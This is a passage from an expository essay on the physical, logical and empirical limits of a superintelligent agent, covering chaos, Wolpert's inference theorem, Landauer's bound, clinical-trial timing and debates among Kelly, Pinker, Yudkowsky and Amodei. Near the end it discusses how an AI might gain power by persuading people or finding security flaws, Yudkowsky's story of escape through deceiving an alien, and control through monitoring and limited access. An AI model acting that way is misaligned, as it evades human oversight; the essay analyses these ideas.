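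Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) got a completely different result on much the same problems. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, they let models edit files and run their code any number of times, as programmers do. They left out one of the five languages because its programs ran too slowly. Across the other four, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. The table shows how GPT-5.4's results in Brainfuck depended on its working conditions.

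| Conditions for GPT-5.4 | Brainfuck problems solved |
|---|---|
| The manual only | 2.5% |
| The manual and up to five rounds of feedback | 6.2% |
| A full workspace, but writing Brainfuck directly | 36% |
| A full workspace and any method | 98.8% |

The last improvement came from the strongest models writing Python programs that generated Brainfuck, rather than writing Brainfuck directly. Nobody had suggested this to them. It let them name memory cells and reuse code that worked. Human programmers do something similar when they write in a convenient language and let a compiler translate it for the machine.

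The low scores in the earlier tests therefore showed mainly that the models couldn't write long, fragile programs with little chance to test them, which few people could do either. The scores didn't show that the models couldn't reason about an unfamiliar language. As with the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, better conditions let a model get far more from the same stored knowledge.

But the models still relied on knowledge, because they turned an unfamiliar problem into one they could solve with what they knew of Python. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well, so the models needed a familiar language but not Python specifically. Making a task unfamiliar doesn't remove what a model knows, and a good reasoner will look for a way to use that knowledge.

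Weaker models seemed to lack usable methods more than general ideas. When Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a written description of the successful strategy, it solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, the same number as before. When they gave it a small library of working Python tools, but no solved problems, it solved 64. Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7 with the same tools. It is hard to say whether the library supplied knowledge or reasoning, because it gave Sonnet information that Sonnet could have worked out itself.

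### Removing memorised text from a model

None of these experiments removes knowledge, but work at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, came closer. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove much of the text that a model has memorised word for word, without needing a list of the passages.

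The method relies on how a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, responds to small changes in its parameters. If a small change in one direction makes the loss rise steeply, the loss has high curvature in that direction. If the loss barely changes, the curvature is low.

For a single memorised passage, the loss has very high curvature in some directions in the model's weights, because a slight change along them can ruin the recitation. The same change hardly affects other texts, so the curvature in those directions is low on average. The model uses general skills for many texts, so damaging them raises the average loss much more.

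The procedure applies this idea to W, a table of parameters in one layer of the network:

1. Run the model on about 20 million words and word fragments. Record the signals that enter W, and how the loss would respond to changes in the signals that leave it.
2. Find the main patterns v₁, v₂, … in the incoming signals and u₁, u₂, … in the responses, with a number for the strength of each. Call these numbers μ₁, μ₂, … and λ₁, λ₂, ….
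3. Rewrite W as a sum of pieces, W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ is the size of the piece that connects incoming pattern j to outgoing pattern i.
4. Estimate the average curvature of each piece as λᵢ × μⱼ.
5. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and delete the rest.

Merullo and colleagues edited three layers of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The edit reduced the proportion it could complete of a set of passages memorised from its training text from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, the proportion fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities fell by different amounts.

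| Ability | Accuracy after the edit, as a share of accuracy before |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics involving arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

This is the best evidence that removing one kind of stored content from a model can leave its reasoning mostly intact. Because the researchers changed the model and observed the effect, it is also direct evidence about cause, which Wang and colleagues' comparisons couldn't provide.

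The percentages make the contrast look somewhat cleaner than it is. Some of the logic tests have only two possible answers. If a model that scores 60% on such a test loses the ability completely, it will still get 50% by guessing, which is 83% of its original score. Guessing doesn't keep scores up in this way on open questions. The retained scores for logic are higher than 83%, so guessing probably doesn't explain them, but it makes small losses harder to see. The edited model also became a little worse at predicting ordinary text, so the edit removed some generally useful things.

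### Why arithmetic fell

The edit affected arithmetic more than recall of facts, even though arithmetic might seem to belong with logic. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The model correctly worked out that it had to add 20, 80 and 160 both before and after the edit, but its answer changed from 260, which is correct, to 220.

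People also do much of their arithmetic from memory. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 rather than working it out. The edit may have removed answers that the model had memorised in the same way. But Merullo and colleagues also suggest that precise calculation may use specialised machinery that few other tasks need. Deleting rarely used pieces would damage this machinery even if it contained no memorised answers.

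What the edit removed depends on which explanation is right. If the model had memorised its sums, the edit removed knowledge, and the sheep problem shows how a chain of reasoning can depend on a stored fact at its last step. If the model had a specialised way to calculate, the edit removed a form of reasoning. The method divides a model's contents by how widely the model uses them, not by whether they are facts or inferences, so it could also remove a rule of logic that the model almost never needed.

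### How far this tests the proposal to strip out knowledge

Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explanation for general readers, connects the work to Karpathy's proposal of a cognitive core. The experiment tests only part of that proposal. The edited model lost most of its ability to recite memorized text, but it could still answer at least 74% as many factual questions as before, so it was far from a reasoner with few facts. Its reasoning didn't improve much either, though a few logic scores rose slightly. Karpathy suggested that forgetting would help models with unfamiliar work, but the researchers didn't test the model on anything like the games in ARC-AGI-3.

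The model was also weak before the edit, answering only about 26% of a set of hard computer science questions. Goodfire asks where more advanced mathematics would rank if someone edited a more capable model, and the answer could differ. A stronger model may follow longer arguments, which give it more chances to need a fact or a calculation that the edit has damaged. Outside researchers can't check this on the leading commercial models, because the procedure requires access to the parameters. They can repeat behavioural tests on those models, as Sharma and colleagues did, but such tests can't show what would remain if the knowledge were removed.

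The high scores when the source was supplied are encouraging for the proposal, because a core that looks things up would work in roughly this way. But the edit removed rarer facts more than common ones. Accuracy about common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy about the chief executives of companies fell by 78% from its original level. A core might never look up these rarer facts.

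## Feats that the laws of physics forbid

The laws of nature make some tasks impossible, even for an agent that knows every rare fact and never makes a mistake in reasoning from them.

The physicist David Deutsch (2012) defines this kind of impossibility more exactly in *Constructor Theory*. He describes a task as turning some input into some output, such as iron ore into steel. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or on how well that thing could keep its ability to perform it again. Otherwise the task is impossible. Keeping the ability matters because a machine with a hidden battery might seem to produce energy from nothing for a week, but it can't continue.

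A possible task also differs from a process that could merely happen by luck, as *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) explains. The laws of motion allow a cup of lukewarm water to separate into a hot half and a cold half if the molecules happen to be moving the right way. But nobody could build a machine that reliably does this and has no other effect.

Physical impossibility is easy to confuse with two other kinds.

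| Kind | Example | What could show the verdict to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Logically impossible | A method that correctly tells, for every program, whether it will stop | Only a mistake in the proof |
| Physically impossible | A message that travels faster than light | A discovery that current physics is mistaken |
| Beyond present technology | A commercial fusion power plant | Somebody building one |

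### Two clear cases

It helps to know when a law of physics forbids something. Deutsch imagines two explanations of why an inventor's perpetual motion machine won't work. One is that an axle exerts too little torque on a wheel, and the other is that the machine would violate a conservation law. Both are true, but an inventor who understands only the first may spend years redesigning the axle.

Conservation of energy alone would not forbid a machine that supplies energy forever, because the machine's own energy could become more and more negative. Deutsch points out that ruling this out also requires a system's energy to have a minimum.

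No signal can travel faster than light, which limits how quickly an agent can respond to distant events. Mars is between about 55 million and 400 million kilometres away, so a radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to get there. If a rock starts to slide towards a rover on Mars, an agent on Earth can't find out and respond in less than 6 minutes. The agent can only give the rover instructions in advance, or put a copy of itself on Mars.

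According to the theory of relativity, if a signal outran light, some observers would see it arrive before anyone had sent it. You could combine two such signals to get a reply before you had asked the question. Relativity does allow some apparent motion faster than light. The spot from a laser pointer can sweep across the Moon that fast, but a person at one edge of the Moon can't use it to send a message to someone at the other edge.

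The fully informed agent would inherit any mistakes in the laws of physics as humans now state them. Deutsch notes that people once disputed whether aeroplanes and nuclear power were possible. Evidence can also seem to refute a true law. In radioactive beta decay, some energy appeared to vanish, which contradicted the well-supported law of conservation of energy. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli correctly suggested that an undetected particle was carrying the energy away. An agent with all the knowledge of 1930 could have thought of Pauli's explanation, but it would have needed new experiments to confirm it.

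### Deutsch's argument that there is no other kind of barrier

If the laws of nature don't forbid a task, could something else make it permanently unachievable? Deutsch argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that nothing could. Either the laws of nature forbid a transformation, or it is "achievable, given the right knowledge". His paper on constructor theory gives the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

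1. Take any physical transformation that no law of nature forbids.
2. Suppose that nobody ever achieves it. This might be an accident, because nobody happened to try.
3. Or there might be a local obstacle, such as a lack of knowledge or wealth, which people could in principle overcome.
4. The only other possibility is an obstacle that would remain no matter what anyone came to know.
5. But then the statement that nobody can ever overcome the obstacle would itself be a law of nature.
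6. This contradicts step 1, so there is no such obstacle.

In a conversation published by Edge in October 2012, Deutsch concluded that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge. This sounds like a very strong version of the view that knowledge guarantees achievement. Three objections help show what his conclusion would mean for the fully informed agent.

In its full form, Deutsch's claim covers transformations "to be performed in a given time with given resources". The short slogan uses the word "achievable", which seems to leave out time and resources. A patient with a year to live would get little comfort from knowing that the laws of physics allow a cure in five hundred years, but this objection works only against the slogan.

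He gives the example of turning hydrogen into gold with a limited supply of energy. If the gold is to have more mass than the hydrogen, the energy must supply the difference, according to E = mc². Turning one gram of hydrogen into two grams of gold therefore takes at least 9 × 10^13 joules, about what a large power station produces in a day. The task is impossible with less energy but may be possible with enough. So "turn hydrogen into gold" describes many different tasks, and the laws of physics forbid only some of them.

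This reply answers the objection, but it also changes how we should classify failures. An engineer with no steel and no way of getting any lacks the means to build a bridge. If we define the task to include her lack of steel and her deadline, the laws of physics may forbid the task. Deutsch distinguishes a task from its "pharaonic" version, which includes making the tools and finding the materials. The name comes from the pharaoh who made the Israelites find their own straw for bricks. An agent may know exactly how to perform a task even if the pharaonic version is impossible in the agent's location.

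A more serious objection is that the fully informed agent may lack the right knowledge because nobody has it. Deutsch would agree, since his argument concerns any knowledge that could exist, and the agent has only what humans know now. Curing a disease, for example, might require knowing the shape of a protein that nobody has studied.

Some of this knowledge may be impossible to acquire. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues that science is already running into cognitive, physical and economic limits. It cites the astronomer Martin Rees's remark that chimpanzees can't understand quantum mechanics, and adds that most humans, including most physicists, can't either.

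*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay on Deutsch's ideas, gives his answer to the cognitive part. Quantum mechanics feels strange, but so does curved spacetime, and people have still learned that spacetime is curved. Deutsch also thinks that a mind able to run any computation can understand anything that can be explained, given enough memory and speed. The point about strangeness is convincing, since physicists use quantum mechanics to design lasers whether or not it makes intuitive sense to them. The point about memory and speed is weaker because a mind may not have enough of either. In an earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch accepted that working out a theory's predictions might take more computation than is physically possible in our universe.

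Suppose someone encrypts a file with a key of 256 random binary digits and then loses the key. Typing 256 digits is easy, so opening the file is achievable given the right knowledge. But finding the right digits might take more steps than anyone could ever carry out. Deutsch's dichotomy can therefore be true of opening the file without helping the owner open it.

The last objection is that the claim is close to the tautology that if we know how to solve a problem, then we know how to solve it. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises this objection and replies that Deutsch is really claiming that the laws of physics are the only barriers to knowledge.

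That reply only partly succeeds. Step 5 counts any permanent obstacle as a law of nature, however odd or specific. If some strange feature of the universe meant nobody could ever cure a certain disease, Deutsch would call this a law, and the dichotomy would still hold. Deutsch more or less accepts this when he says that the absence of a third possibility is "built into constructor theory".

He thinks such principles can be tested indirectly. Nobody could refute the conservation of energy with a single experiment on beta decay, because an invisible particle might always account for the missing energy. But the existence of that particle was a new prediction that physicists could test. It is harder to think of a similar test for the dichotomy. If people fail at something for a thousand years, a supporter can say that they lack the knowledge or that they haven't yet found the law that forbids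 it.

The argument is still useful as a rule for debate. Someone who claims a task is impossible for every agent should be able to name the law that forbids it. Deutsch complains that disputes about fusion power, immortality and molecular machines have mostly depended on intuition. The rule doesn't help those who claim a task is possible find out how to do it.

### Why nobody can predict a long game of pinball

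Prediction is one of the few areas where people have calculated a limit that applies to any agent, however intelligent. AI Impacts calculated one for a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces between three round posts on a flat, frictionless board. Each post has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are at least 5 cm. The ball loses no speed when it bounces.

Imagine launching the ball twice in the same direction, with the second path a tiny distance to one side of the first. Because the post is round, the two paths hit it at slightly different angles:

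1. If a path is a distance b to one side of the post's centre, it hits the post at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ.
2. A small difference in position, db, therefore produces a difference in angle of dθ = db ÷ (R cos θ).
3. The ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrived, so afterwards the directions of the two paths differ by 2dθ.
4. By the time they reach the next post, the paths are at least 2L dθ apart. This is at least (2L ÷ R) × db, since cos θ is never more than 1.

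With these measurements, 2L ÷ R is 5, so the gap between the paths grows at least fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Paths that started one atom's width apart (10^-10 metres) are now about 2.4 cm apart. That is more than the radius of a post, so if one path hits the centre of the next post, the other misses it.

Better measurement helps little, because measuring the starting position five times as precisely adds only one bounce to the forecast. The table shows how many bounces pass before the uncertainty exceeds the radius of a post.

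| Uncertainty about the starting position | Bounces before the forecast fails |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| A hundredth of a millimetre | 5 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |
| About 10^-17 metres | 22 |

The geometry is simple enough to do with a ruler and compass, and an agent that knew the exact starting position could follow the ball indefinitely. The limit on prediction therefore does not come from a lack of thinking.

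Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from having that exact knowledge. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more precisely you know a ball's position, the less precisely you can know its momentum, and an error in momentum soon becomes an error in position. No instrument can therefore extend the prediction beyond some number of bounces. Without this limit, an agent could always hope to predict one more by building a better instrument.

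AI Impacts treats an atom's width as the limit in principle, which seems too strict. For a steel ball of about 80 grams, a rough calculation from the uncertainty principle alone gives a limit nearer 10^-17 metres (the last row of the table). An atom's width is more realistic for any actual machine, because the atoms in the ball and posts constantly jiggle. With either limit, the forecast fails within a couple of dozen bounces.

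Treating the ball as a quantum object doesn't improve the forecast. AI Impacts explains that the ball's wave function, which gives the probability of finding the ball in each place, spreads out at the same rate as the uncertainty in the ordinary calculation. After enough bounces, the wave function covers the whole board. Even if the agent calculated the probabilities perfectly, it still wouldn't know where the ball would be.

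### Controlling what nobody can predict

Good pinball players still score far more than bad ones. AI Impacts notes that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They mostly avoid the parts of the board where the ball's path is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially.

The limit of 12 bounces applies to a player who launches the ball and then leaves it alone. If she could nudge the ball after every bounce, and knew its position each time to a tenth of a millimetre, she would need to predict only the next bounce, by which time the error would typically have grown to about half a millimetre. She could then measure and nudge again, and keep the ball between the posts for as long as she liked.

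Weather forecasting has a similar limit. According to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, detailed simulations that look more than about ten days ahead do worse than the historical average for the place and season. But even without an accurate forecast, people can plant crops that suit the climate or carry an umbrella. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) adds that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, though keeping it under control would require daily adjustments.

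So chaos needn't make a very intelligent agent ineffective, any more than it does people. To argue that such an agent would gain little over humans, someone would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. Nobody has shown this, and continuing progress in science and engineering is evidence against it.

Chaos makes some plans unreliable. An agent couldn't say one carefully chosen sentence to a stranger and rely on it to cause a specific event years later, through a long chain of encounters it couldn't influence. It would have to check on progress and intervene again. Other people could notice and respond, so events would be much harder to control than a pinball.

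How far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted also depends on how quickly errors grow. AI Impacts suggests that the slow movement of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but that errors probably take at least 100,000 years to grow significantly. Chaos in the mantle therefore doesn't prevent useful forecasts over a human lifetime. In parts of the brain, errors can grow significantly in less than a second. Where a person's brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would soon stop matching it. Much of people's behaviour is still predictable. For example, your colleagues will probably come to work tomorrow. AI Impacts accepts that it isn't clear how much of the brain's chaos affects what people do.

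Some researchers think that chaos makes intelligence less valuable for long-term goals. AI Impacts reports that Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman pointed to Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They inferred that intelligence matters more in work with a shorter horizon. But politicians and executives may owe their jobs partly to charisma, which would also explain the data. AI Impacts concludes that when the future is chaotic, the advantage of greater intelligence may be smaller than people expect, but is probably not close to zero.

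### A question that an agent can't answer correctly

In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. If it could also analyse all this information, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Chaos and quantum mechanics are serious problems for Laplace's idea, but Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, found another problem that would remain even in a universe without them. This problem arises because the intellect is part of the universe it is trying to predict.

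Suppose you ask an agent at nine o'clock whether a lamp will be off at noon, and it has to answer yes or no by ten. You have wired the lamp so that "yes" turns it on and "no" leaves it off. If the agent answers yes, the lamp will be on at noon, and if it answers no, the lamp will be off, so either answer is wrong even if the agent knows about the wiring.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a simpler version of the mathematics. He describes an agent, together with any instruments it uses, by two functions of the complete history of the universe, u:

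- X(u) is how someone has set the agent up, including which question it is considering.
- Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no.

The agent can "infer" a fact about the universe if, for each value the fact could have, some setup of the agent guarantees that it correctly answers whether the fact has that value. This definition covers observing, remembering and controlling things as well as predicting them. Wolpert proves that every such agent has something it can't infer. The proof uses the agent's own answer as the fact and asks whether that answer is "no". If the agent says "yes", the correct answer is "no", and if it says "no", the correct answer is "yes", so it can't answer correctly.

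This is the same argument that rules out a program for telling whether other programs will stop, so the limit is logical and would hold under any laws of physics. It would apply however fast or clever the agent was, even if the agent were allowed to answer after the event.

A second agent could easily predict the lamp, as long as the lamp didn't depend on that agent's answer. But adding helpers doesn't remove the limit, because the whole team counts as a single agent, and there is something it can't infer. Wolpert also proves that two agents can't always be right about each other if each can be set up independently of the other. For example, Bob could be asked whether Alice is answering yes, while Alice is asked whether Bob is answering no. If both are right and Bob answers yes, then Alice is answering yes, so Bob is answering no. If both are right and Bob answers no, then Alice is answering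 no, so Bob is answering yes. Both cases are contradictory, so at least one agent must be wrong.

The theorem shows that no agent can answer every question about its own universe, but this limits an agent very little in practice. The agent with the lamp fails only because the rules require a yes or a no. Otherwise it could say, "The lamp will do the opposite of whatever I answer," which would be true and complete.

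The theorem also doesn't rule out forecasting events that the forecast itself affects. Wolpert criticises an earlier claim that such forecasts are impossible, pointing out that control theory already deals with these cases. Suppose a traffic service knows that drivers will avoid a road if it predicts a long delay. It may find a prediction, say ten minutes, that is still correct after drivers hear it and change their plans. The lamp example is different because no answer stays correct once the agent has given it.

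### The energy needed to compute

Physics also limits how much computing an agent can do. Erasing a bit of information, for example by resetting a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before, turns two possible states into one. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that the lost distinction has to reappear in the surroundings as heat. The minimum energy for each erased bit is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. That is a tiny amount, and real computers use far more per operation.

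But tiny amounts of energy add up when a problem is intractable. To open the encrypted file by trial and error, an agent might have to try 2^256 keys, or about 1.2 × 10^77. If it erases one bit for each key, it needs at least 3 × 10^56 joules. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, so the search would use its entire output for some 3 × 10^22 years, far longer than the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10^10 years.

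Running the computer at a lower temperature would reduce the energy it needs, but only by a factor of 100 even at the temperature of deep space, about 3 kelvins.

An agent could avoid this limit by not erasing anything. In a reversible computation, every step can run backwards, so the computer can clear its intermediate results by undoing the steps that produced them. Landauer's bound then sets no minimum energy for each step. Still, a reversible computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would take about 4 × 10^51 years to try them all.

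A better algorithm can save both time and energy. In 1996, the computer scientist Lov Grover found a way for a quantum computer to search N possibilities in roughly √N steps. For the encrypted file, this reduces 2^256 steps to about 2^128. If each step erased one bit, the minimum energy would fall to about 10^18 joules, which the Sun gives off in less than three billionths of a second. This estimate is too low, since each step would involve many operations. Nobody has built a quantum computer remotely capable of such a search. Still, the example shows that estimates of the minimum energy depend heavily on which algorithm is assumed.

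Landauer's bound therefore rules out one way of finding the key with the energy available. The agent might still open the file by discovering a weakness in the encryption, or by finding the key on a piece of paper in the owner's desk.

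## Feats that physics allows but thought alone does not reach

If the key to an encrypted file might be in the owner's desk drawer, someone has to open the drawer to find out. Physics allows this, but an agent can't settle the question by thinking more, because everything it knows is consistent with both possibilities.

Science has the same difficulty when the available evidence fits two or more incompatible theories, a situation philosophers call underdetermination. Suppose health records show that 10% of people who take a certain supplement develop heart disease within five years, compared with 15% of people who don't take it. The records fit the theory that the supplement protects the heart, but they also fit the theory that it does nothing and the people who take it have less heart disease because they tend to exercise.

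An agent with good records of exercise could compare people who exercised equally, but the true cause might be something nobody recorded. Raye's *Universal Limits on Intelligence* cites results by the computer scientist Judea Pearl showing that observation alone can't distinguish certain causal structures, no matter how much data there is. Someone has to intervene, in this case by tossing a coin to decide who gets the supplement. Because the result of the toss doesn't depend on exercise or anything else about the people, the first theory now predicts a difference between the groups and the second predicts none.

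For years, women who took hormones after menopause seemed to have less heart disease than women who didn't. In 2002, a large randomized trial found that the hormones gave no such protection.

A new observation doesn't always settle a question, because a prediction also depends on assumptions about the equipment. When the Glasgow group got low readings from their Russian sapphire, the cause could have been the crystal or the way they had hung it. Bohm's and Everett's accounts of quantum mechanics, as physicists usually state them, even make the same predictions for every experiment. An agent might never learn which is true, but no engineering project would fail as a result.

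### A trial that takes five years

How many people would a trial of the supplement need? With 100 in each group, we would expect about 15 cases of heart disease without it and 10 with it. But if the supplement did nothing, chance would still produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

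- p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, here 0.10 and 0.15.
- 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to the usual 5%.
- 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it is real.

The first part is 7.84, the part in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175, and the last part is 0.05² = 0.0025. So n is about 680, or 1,360 people altogether.

The difference between the rates is squared, so weak treatments need enormous trials.

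| Rate without treatment | Rate with treatment | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14% | 19,400 |
| 15% | 10% | 680 |
| 15% | 5% | 140 |

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and measuring a small benefit takes a huge study. He points out that regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines in nine months, and thinks two months would have been enough. An agent that found much better drugs would therefore need smaller trials.

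But a smaller trial isn't necessarily a shorter one. Suppose the supplement has no effect until the fifth year. A very fast agent might design the trial in a second, enrol all 1,360 people on the same day and analyse the results in another second, but it would still have to wait five years for the data. Following 6,800 people for one year would produce as many person-years of data but would miss the effect.

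### The case against "thinkism"

In *Thinkism*, an essay on The Technium, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, generalises from delays like this. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by itself. He argues against a scenario in which a new superintelligence works out in a few hours how proteins fold, emails orders to laboratories, and has the parts for a self-assembling nanomachine within two days. He says "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

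He argues that nobody can learn how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist. Collecting the data takes experiments, and no amount of intelligence will speed up cells' slow metabolism. He also thinks physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

Physicists might discover something without new experiments, by noticing a pattern in old collider data or finding that two accepted theories contradict each other. Swanson learned something new about Raynaud's syndrome from papers already published, although it took a trial to show that he was right.

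Protein folding is also a mixed example for Kelly. Since 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of many proteins in minutes or hours, a task that once took months or years of laboratory work, so that part of the scenario no longer looks absurd. But AlphaFold could spare researchers this kind of experiment because it learned from about 170,000 structures they had already measured over some fifty years.

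In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of knowledge. He argues that people gain knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them against reality, at the pace events unfold, and that running an algorithm faster doesn't replace the test. He adds that reading the whole internet wouldn't make a system omniscient, since "Big Data is still finite data".

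Mathematics is an exception, because a proof needs no test against the world. We also can't tell how much an agent could learn from data just from knowing that the data are finite. A detective, for example, has finitely many clues, but they may be enough to identify the murderer.

### How much a good reasoner could learn from a few pictures

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) tells a story about how far people are from using all the information in their data. On an imaginary Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, like the ones and zeros of a message. They stop after about a month and a half, having sent 4,194,304 bits.

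The message is a grid, 512 cells wide and 256 high, with 32 bits in each cell. People across the planet study it for years, and two theories remain. The grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a pattern that changes step by step according to fixed rules. Ten years later the stars start again. Within 128 bits, or about two minutes, the new grid fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and rules out the leading automaton theories. Later grids help physicists work out the laws of the other universe.

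Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a possible theory by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's.

He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data. On average, the answer to a yes-or-no question can't eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. But thirty ideal questions could pick out one possibility from a billion. He objects when people assume that human scientists must be close to the limit just because one exists.

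The story is a good objection to Pinker's point about finite data, but it gives its reasoners several advantages. The stars change by a factor of exactly 256, with no noise or missing bits. The sender arranged the data to show moving objects, whereas a hospital's records may leave out the one thing that matters. The reasoners also have a decade for each grid. By the end, half a billion years have passed for them and three days for the aliens, so to the aliens they appear to work about 60 billion times as fast.

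Even with these advantages, years of thinking didn't show the humans which of the two theories was right. The second grid did, and it arrived without anyone having to build an instrument. The humans later escape into the alien universe by reading the aliens' physics papers, sending orders to alien laboratories and paying an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials. Their success depends on the aliens' experiments and labor as well as their own intelligence.

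*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, written by a computational physicist in 2023, responds to the claim about the apple. A video of two falling apples shows both accelerating downwards, not towards each other. Newton's theory implies that they also attract each other, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton. A light breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind to measure the gravitational attraction between objects.

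The video would also fit other theories, for example that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship or that the ground pulls on everything equally. The physicist adds that his own pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither Newton's law nor Einstein's.

One commenter answered that general relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory when stated mathematically, so an agent could reasonably consider both. That defends what Yudkowsky actually claimed. But considering a theory is different from knowing that it is true, and an engineer correcting satellite clocks has to know which theory to use.

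The fully informed agent is in a much better position than the one with the webcam, because it has Cavendish's results and everyone else's. Nobody knows how many conclusions could still be drawn from those results. The physicist agrees that a superintelligence given all the same experiments could have found the laws of physics much faster than people did. So he and Yudkowsky disagree less about reasoning than about the evidence available to the reasoner.

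### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much more a business would produce if it added one more worker or machine and kept everything else the same. The answer depends on what the business already has. Similarly, an air force with more pilots than planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei, who uses this example, suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period.

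The five factors on his list correspond to the planes in this comparison. He says particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too little data to choose between them, so greater intelligence would help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Over longer periods, an agent can loosen some of these limits, for example by helping to reform the rules for clinical trials, but it can't change the laws of physics.

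Biology is his main test case. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter cells, drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. He guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

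One of his examples is CRISPR, a gene-editing method derived from the immune system of bacteria. He argues that scientists had known of the bacterial sequences since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use them this way. Researchers didn't show experimentally that the sequences were part of an immune system until 2007, and they worked out other essential parts of the mechanism only later, so the delay was not simply a failure of thought. A cleverer biologist in 1990 might have guessed some of this and chosen the right experiments, but she couldn't have found the answer in published research.

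His tenfold figure is an informed guess. It depends on how much of the usual delay comes from poor ideas and how much from waiting for results, and his examples don't separate the two.

### Intelligence and power

An agent can also have a good idea and be unable to act on it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power and argue that human power comes more from using tools than from raw intelligence. People ten thousand years ago had brains much like ours, but they couldn't cross an ocean in a day or treat an infection with antibiotics.

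For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor think "superintelligence", as people usually imagine it, is an incoherent idea. It treats a system's power as a direct result of how clever it is. They also think people can control capable systems in many ways, such as by monitoring them and giving them only the access a task requires.

The distinction between intelligence and power is useful for the fully informed agent, which knows how to build every tool but may not have any. Intelligence might still help an agent gain power, for example by earning money, persuading people to help or finding a security flaw. The humans in Yudkowsky's story have no way to act physically in the alien universe until they deceive an alien.

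Pinker calls an AI without human cooperation "an impotent brain in a vat". That is roughly true of a system that only produces text, but people may cooperate willingly. If a company connects a system to its laboratories because doing so is profitable, the system gains power without outwitting anyone. How much a capable agent can do therefore depends partly on what people decide to give it.

### One year or ten

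In their April 2025 conversation, Patel, Alexander and Kokotajlo argued about what would happen if people did cooperate. Kokotajlo and Alexander had written a scenario in which superintelligent systems, with the government's support, transform industry in about a year. Patel doubted that a research programme could move that fast, however clever the researchers.

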